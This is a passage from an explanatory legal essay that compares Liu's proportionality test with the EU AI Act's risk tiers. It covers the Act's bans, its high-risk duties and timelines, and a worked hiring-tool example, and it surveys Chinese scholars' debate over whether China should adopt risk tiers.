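The test would easily justify simpler forms and publicly funded testing for small firms, because a filing that costs a large company very little may take up much of a start-up's budget. A blanket exemption would be harder to justify, because a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its product. Four people can adapt a powerful downloadable model to give medical advice, and the patients who use it need the same safety checks as patients who use a large company's product.

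## How does Liu's approach compare with the risk tiers of the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act settles most questions of proportionality in advance. It sorts AI systems into legal categories, called risk tiers, according to the danger they pose, and sets fixed duties for each tier. Under Liu's four-step test, a regulator has to justify each measure separately. Liu's 2022 article predates the Act, so the comparison again rests on his general theory.

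Liu's test is a method for writing laws such as the Act, so a regulator could follow it and still end up with risk tiers. The European Commission did something similar before it proposed the Act in 2021, when its impact assessment considered a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, binding rules for risky systems only, and binding rules for all AI. The Commission chose binding rules for risky systems and voluntary codes for the rest.

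### The Act's categories

The strictest category is a list of banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. Some bans have exceptions. For example, police may use real-time facial recognition in public in a few situations. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

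A system is high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a surgical robot. It can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Wolfgang Däubler (2024), a German labour lawyer, explains the exceptions in *《欧盟人工智能法案》的背景、主要内容与评价*, a commentary on the Act. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it only does a narrow task, such as checking that an application is complete. This exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals. Däubler expects many disputes over what counts as narrow.

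Below this level, the Act mainly requires transparency. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must make AI-generated images, audio, video and text recognisable as such. Most other systems, such as spam filters, are minimal-risk, and the Act imposes no specific duties for them.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules because they have no single use to classify. Their providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though the provider can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attacks.

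### Duties and relief

The provider of a high-risk system has to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life, including foreseeable misuse
- use suitable training data and check it for bias
- write technical documentation, keep it for ten years, and build in automatic logs
- design the system so that people can supervise it, and make it adequately accurate and secure
- run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before sale.

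Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and report new risks and serious incidents. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. Deployers must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or supports a decision about them. Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score borrowers, must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

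Däubler notes that deployers have much lighter duties even though they control the system in practice. Liu's necessity requirement could justify much of this difference when the provider can fix a fault more cheaply than the deployer, as with the bank's loan model. Under the Act, a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties.

The Act lets small firms use a simplified form for technical documentation and sets lower maximum fines for them. It also lets providers scale quality management to their size, but they must still achieve the required level of protection. Däubler therefore expects little relief from this provision and fears that the record-keeping will hold small firms back. In *EU AI Act implementation* (2026), an article for the ALFIE research project, Philip Haynes writes that amendments adopted this year further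 simplify the duties of smaller organisations.

Each member state must also have a regulatory sandbox running by August 2027. Small firms can generally join free of charge. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, but it remains liable for harm to others. This is less generous than the sandboxes Liu describes, in which regulators relax the rules themselves. In *歐盟《人工智慧法》之制度設計、規範內涵與治理侷限* (2025), Lin Ching-Fu, a legal scholar in Taiwan, warns that sandboxes may also fragment regulation.

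### When the rules apply

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The current dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, are:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
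| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI content by certain systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring |
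| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The two sets of high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. They were delayed partly because too few technical standards were ready. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still unfinished.

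Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes mostly cosmetic, because they give the EU more time but leave excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Liu would probably have some sympathy with this criticism, since delaying an unnecessarily heavy duty from 2026 to 2027 helps firms prepare but does not make the duty lighter.

### A hiring tool under both approaches

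Suppose an employer buys software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. The Act lists this use as high-risk, and the exception for narrow tasks does not apply because the software profiles people. From December 2027, the vendor will have to test for bias, document the system and complete the assessment before selling it. The employer will have to appoint a competent supervisor and tell applicants about the software. If the vendor added a feature that reads applicants' emotions from video interviews, the ban on emotion recognition at work would probably apply. A tool on the market by December 2027 is exempt from most of the new duties unless its design later changes significantly.

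A regulator using Liu's test would start with the purpose, perhaps preventing unlawful discrimination against applicants. Bias testing serves that purpose. Telling applicants about the software may lead someone to complain, but it helps less because a notice does not correct a biased ranking.

A vendor's size could affect the results for necessity and balance. Suppose full compliance costs any vendor €100,000 a year and prevents one wrongful rejection per 1,000 applicants. A vendor whose tool ranks 500,000 people a year would prevent 500 wrongful rejections at €200 each, while one whose tool ranks 2,000 would prevent two at €50,000 each. If a shared public test caught the same errors and cost the small vendor €5,000, it would be preferable under Liu's necessity requirement. If it caught fewer, the regulator would have to decide whether the saving justified weaker protection for those 2,000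 applicants.

### Predictability, cost and revision

The Act makes it easier for the vendor to plan, because the vendor can look up its system's category years before launch. Under inclusive and prudent regulation, a vendor may not know when the observation period will end or what rules will follow. But without finished standards, even a vendor that knows its category under the Act cannot be sure how much bias testing will satisfy the law.

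Broad categories also save the cost of judging each product. Suppose there are 1,000 hiring tools, full compliance costs €100,000 per tool, and assessing a tool individually costs €30,000. Assessing them all would cost €30 million. Applying the full duties to every tool would waste less than that if fewer than 300 of the tools were harmless. But Liu does not require an assessment of every product, so a regulator could apply his test to narrower groups, such as tools that reject applicants automatically and tools that only suggest interview questions.

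A blanket rule can pass a strict necessity test. In *Pesce*, a 2016 case about a disease attacking Italian olive trees, the EU Court of Justice held that precautionary measures must be the least restrictive of the suitable options. It still upheld an order to remove all host plants within 100 metres of an infected one, because plants that looked healthy could carry the disease. Similar reasoning could support a broad category of AI systems where regulators cannot reliably identify the harmless ones.

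The Act's lists are harder to revise than an agency's own rules. The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III without a full new law, but adding the ninth ban and setting new dates required one. That law took almost eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to signature, which is fairly quick for EU legislation. Chinese agencies rewrote the draft measures on generative AI in three months. The speed helped developers in that case, but an agency can add duties as quickly as it removes them, which makes long investments riskier.

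### Rare and severe harm

The Act is more cautious about rare disasters than Liu, whose default is to watch first. Its duties for models with systemic risk apply because of what a model may be able to do, before it has harmed anyone. Liu makes an exception for imminent market failure, but this may not help, because a regulator may never be convinced that an unprecedented danger is close. The Act avoids this problem by requiring the largest developers to produce evidence.

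The threshold of 10^25 calculations is easy to check but measures danger only indirectly. A smaller model trained on specialised biological data could be more dangerous than a larger one trained on novels. The Commission can reduce this problem by designating models below the threshold, if it knows about them.

Proportionality also affects how much testing regulators may demand. EU law requires regulators to match their actions to their objectives. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluations of the most advanced models should therefore provide meaningful information about risk without placing an excessive burden on the provider. It describes an opportunity to develop scientific methods for striking this balance within evaluations.

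Even after the Act has assigned a model to its strictest class, regulators still need something like Liu's final step to decide how thorough the tests should be. An invented example shows what they would have to estimate. Suppose an automated evaluation costs €200,000 and finds 60% of dangerous abilities, while one by outside experts costs €2 million and finds 90%. If the developer fixes whatever is found, the expert evaluation removes another 30% of the expected harm for an extra €1.8 million, so it is worthwhile if the total expected harm exceeds €6 million. A 1% chance of €1 billion in damage would justify the expert evaluation, because the expected harm is €10 million, but a 0.1% chance would not, because the expected harm is only €1 million.

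### Should China copy the tiers?

Chinese scholars disagree about whether the tiers apply proportionality well. Song argues that all three classic requirements of proportionality support risk tiers, and that treating very different risks alike would violate equal treatment. Song's argument concerns risk regulation in general and mentions AI only in passing, but some Chinese AI rules already follow this approach. Shanghai and Shenzhen, for example, encourage the use of disclosure for low- and medium-risk AI products.

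Song gives other reasons why tiers can fail, besides the neglect of small dangers. Many relevant facts do not fit into a score or category, so a crude set of tiers may become another one-size-fits-all rule. Companies may work on the indicators that determine their tier and neglect other dangers. Fixed tiers can also leave regulators and companies less room to negotiate solutions. Song's remedies include better indicators and light supervision for the lowest tier, such as guidance and occasional inspections. The EU's minimal-risk category has little such supervision.

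Huang Hai and Wang Shuai (2024), of Minzu University of China, are more enthusiastic about the European model. In *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理*, they praise the Act for imposing stricter duties as risk increases and recommend a dedicated Chinese AI law with tiers guided by proportionality. They would add sandboxes that exempt companies from some compliance duties. Their plan is compatible with Liu's test if the legislature applies the test when it draws the tiers and again when a tier proves too strict or too lenient.

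Ding Xiaodong of Renmin University would not copy the tiers. In *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), Ding argues that the Act's grading is unscientific and rigid because the EU tried to regulate very different risks uniformly. A faulty lift and a biased loan decision, for instance, cause different kinds of harm. Ding would regulate AI by its context of use and direct most rules at the organisations that use it or the products that contain it. Developers would mostly regulate themselves, except where national security or major public safety is at stake.

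Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) compare the EU law with Chinese proposals in *人工智能立法* and take a middle position. They want China to learn from the Act and set a clear safety minimum, but to adjust the rules to the context. A June 2026 essay, *中國人工智能立法*, warns that a law built around a list of risks may stop matching what the technology can do. Wang Yi reports the criticism that strict tiers make it harder for small European firms to innovate.

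Ding's approach is probably closer to Liu's than a direct copy of the Act would be, because necessity depends heavily on context. But the Act also accounts for context, since Annex III classifies systems by use. The dispute is partly about how finely to divide those uses and who may change the divisions.

Ding differs more sharply from the Act on timing. For private companies, Ding would rely heavily on tort law, under which people sue after they are harmed. That could work for a broken robot, whose owner can see the damage. But an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool may never learn that software ranked the applicants, let alone that it treated others differently. Unless the law required companies to test the tool and tell applicants about it in advance, few applicants would have the evidence to sue.
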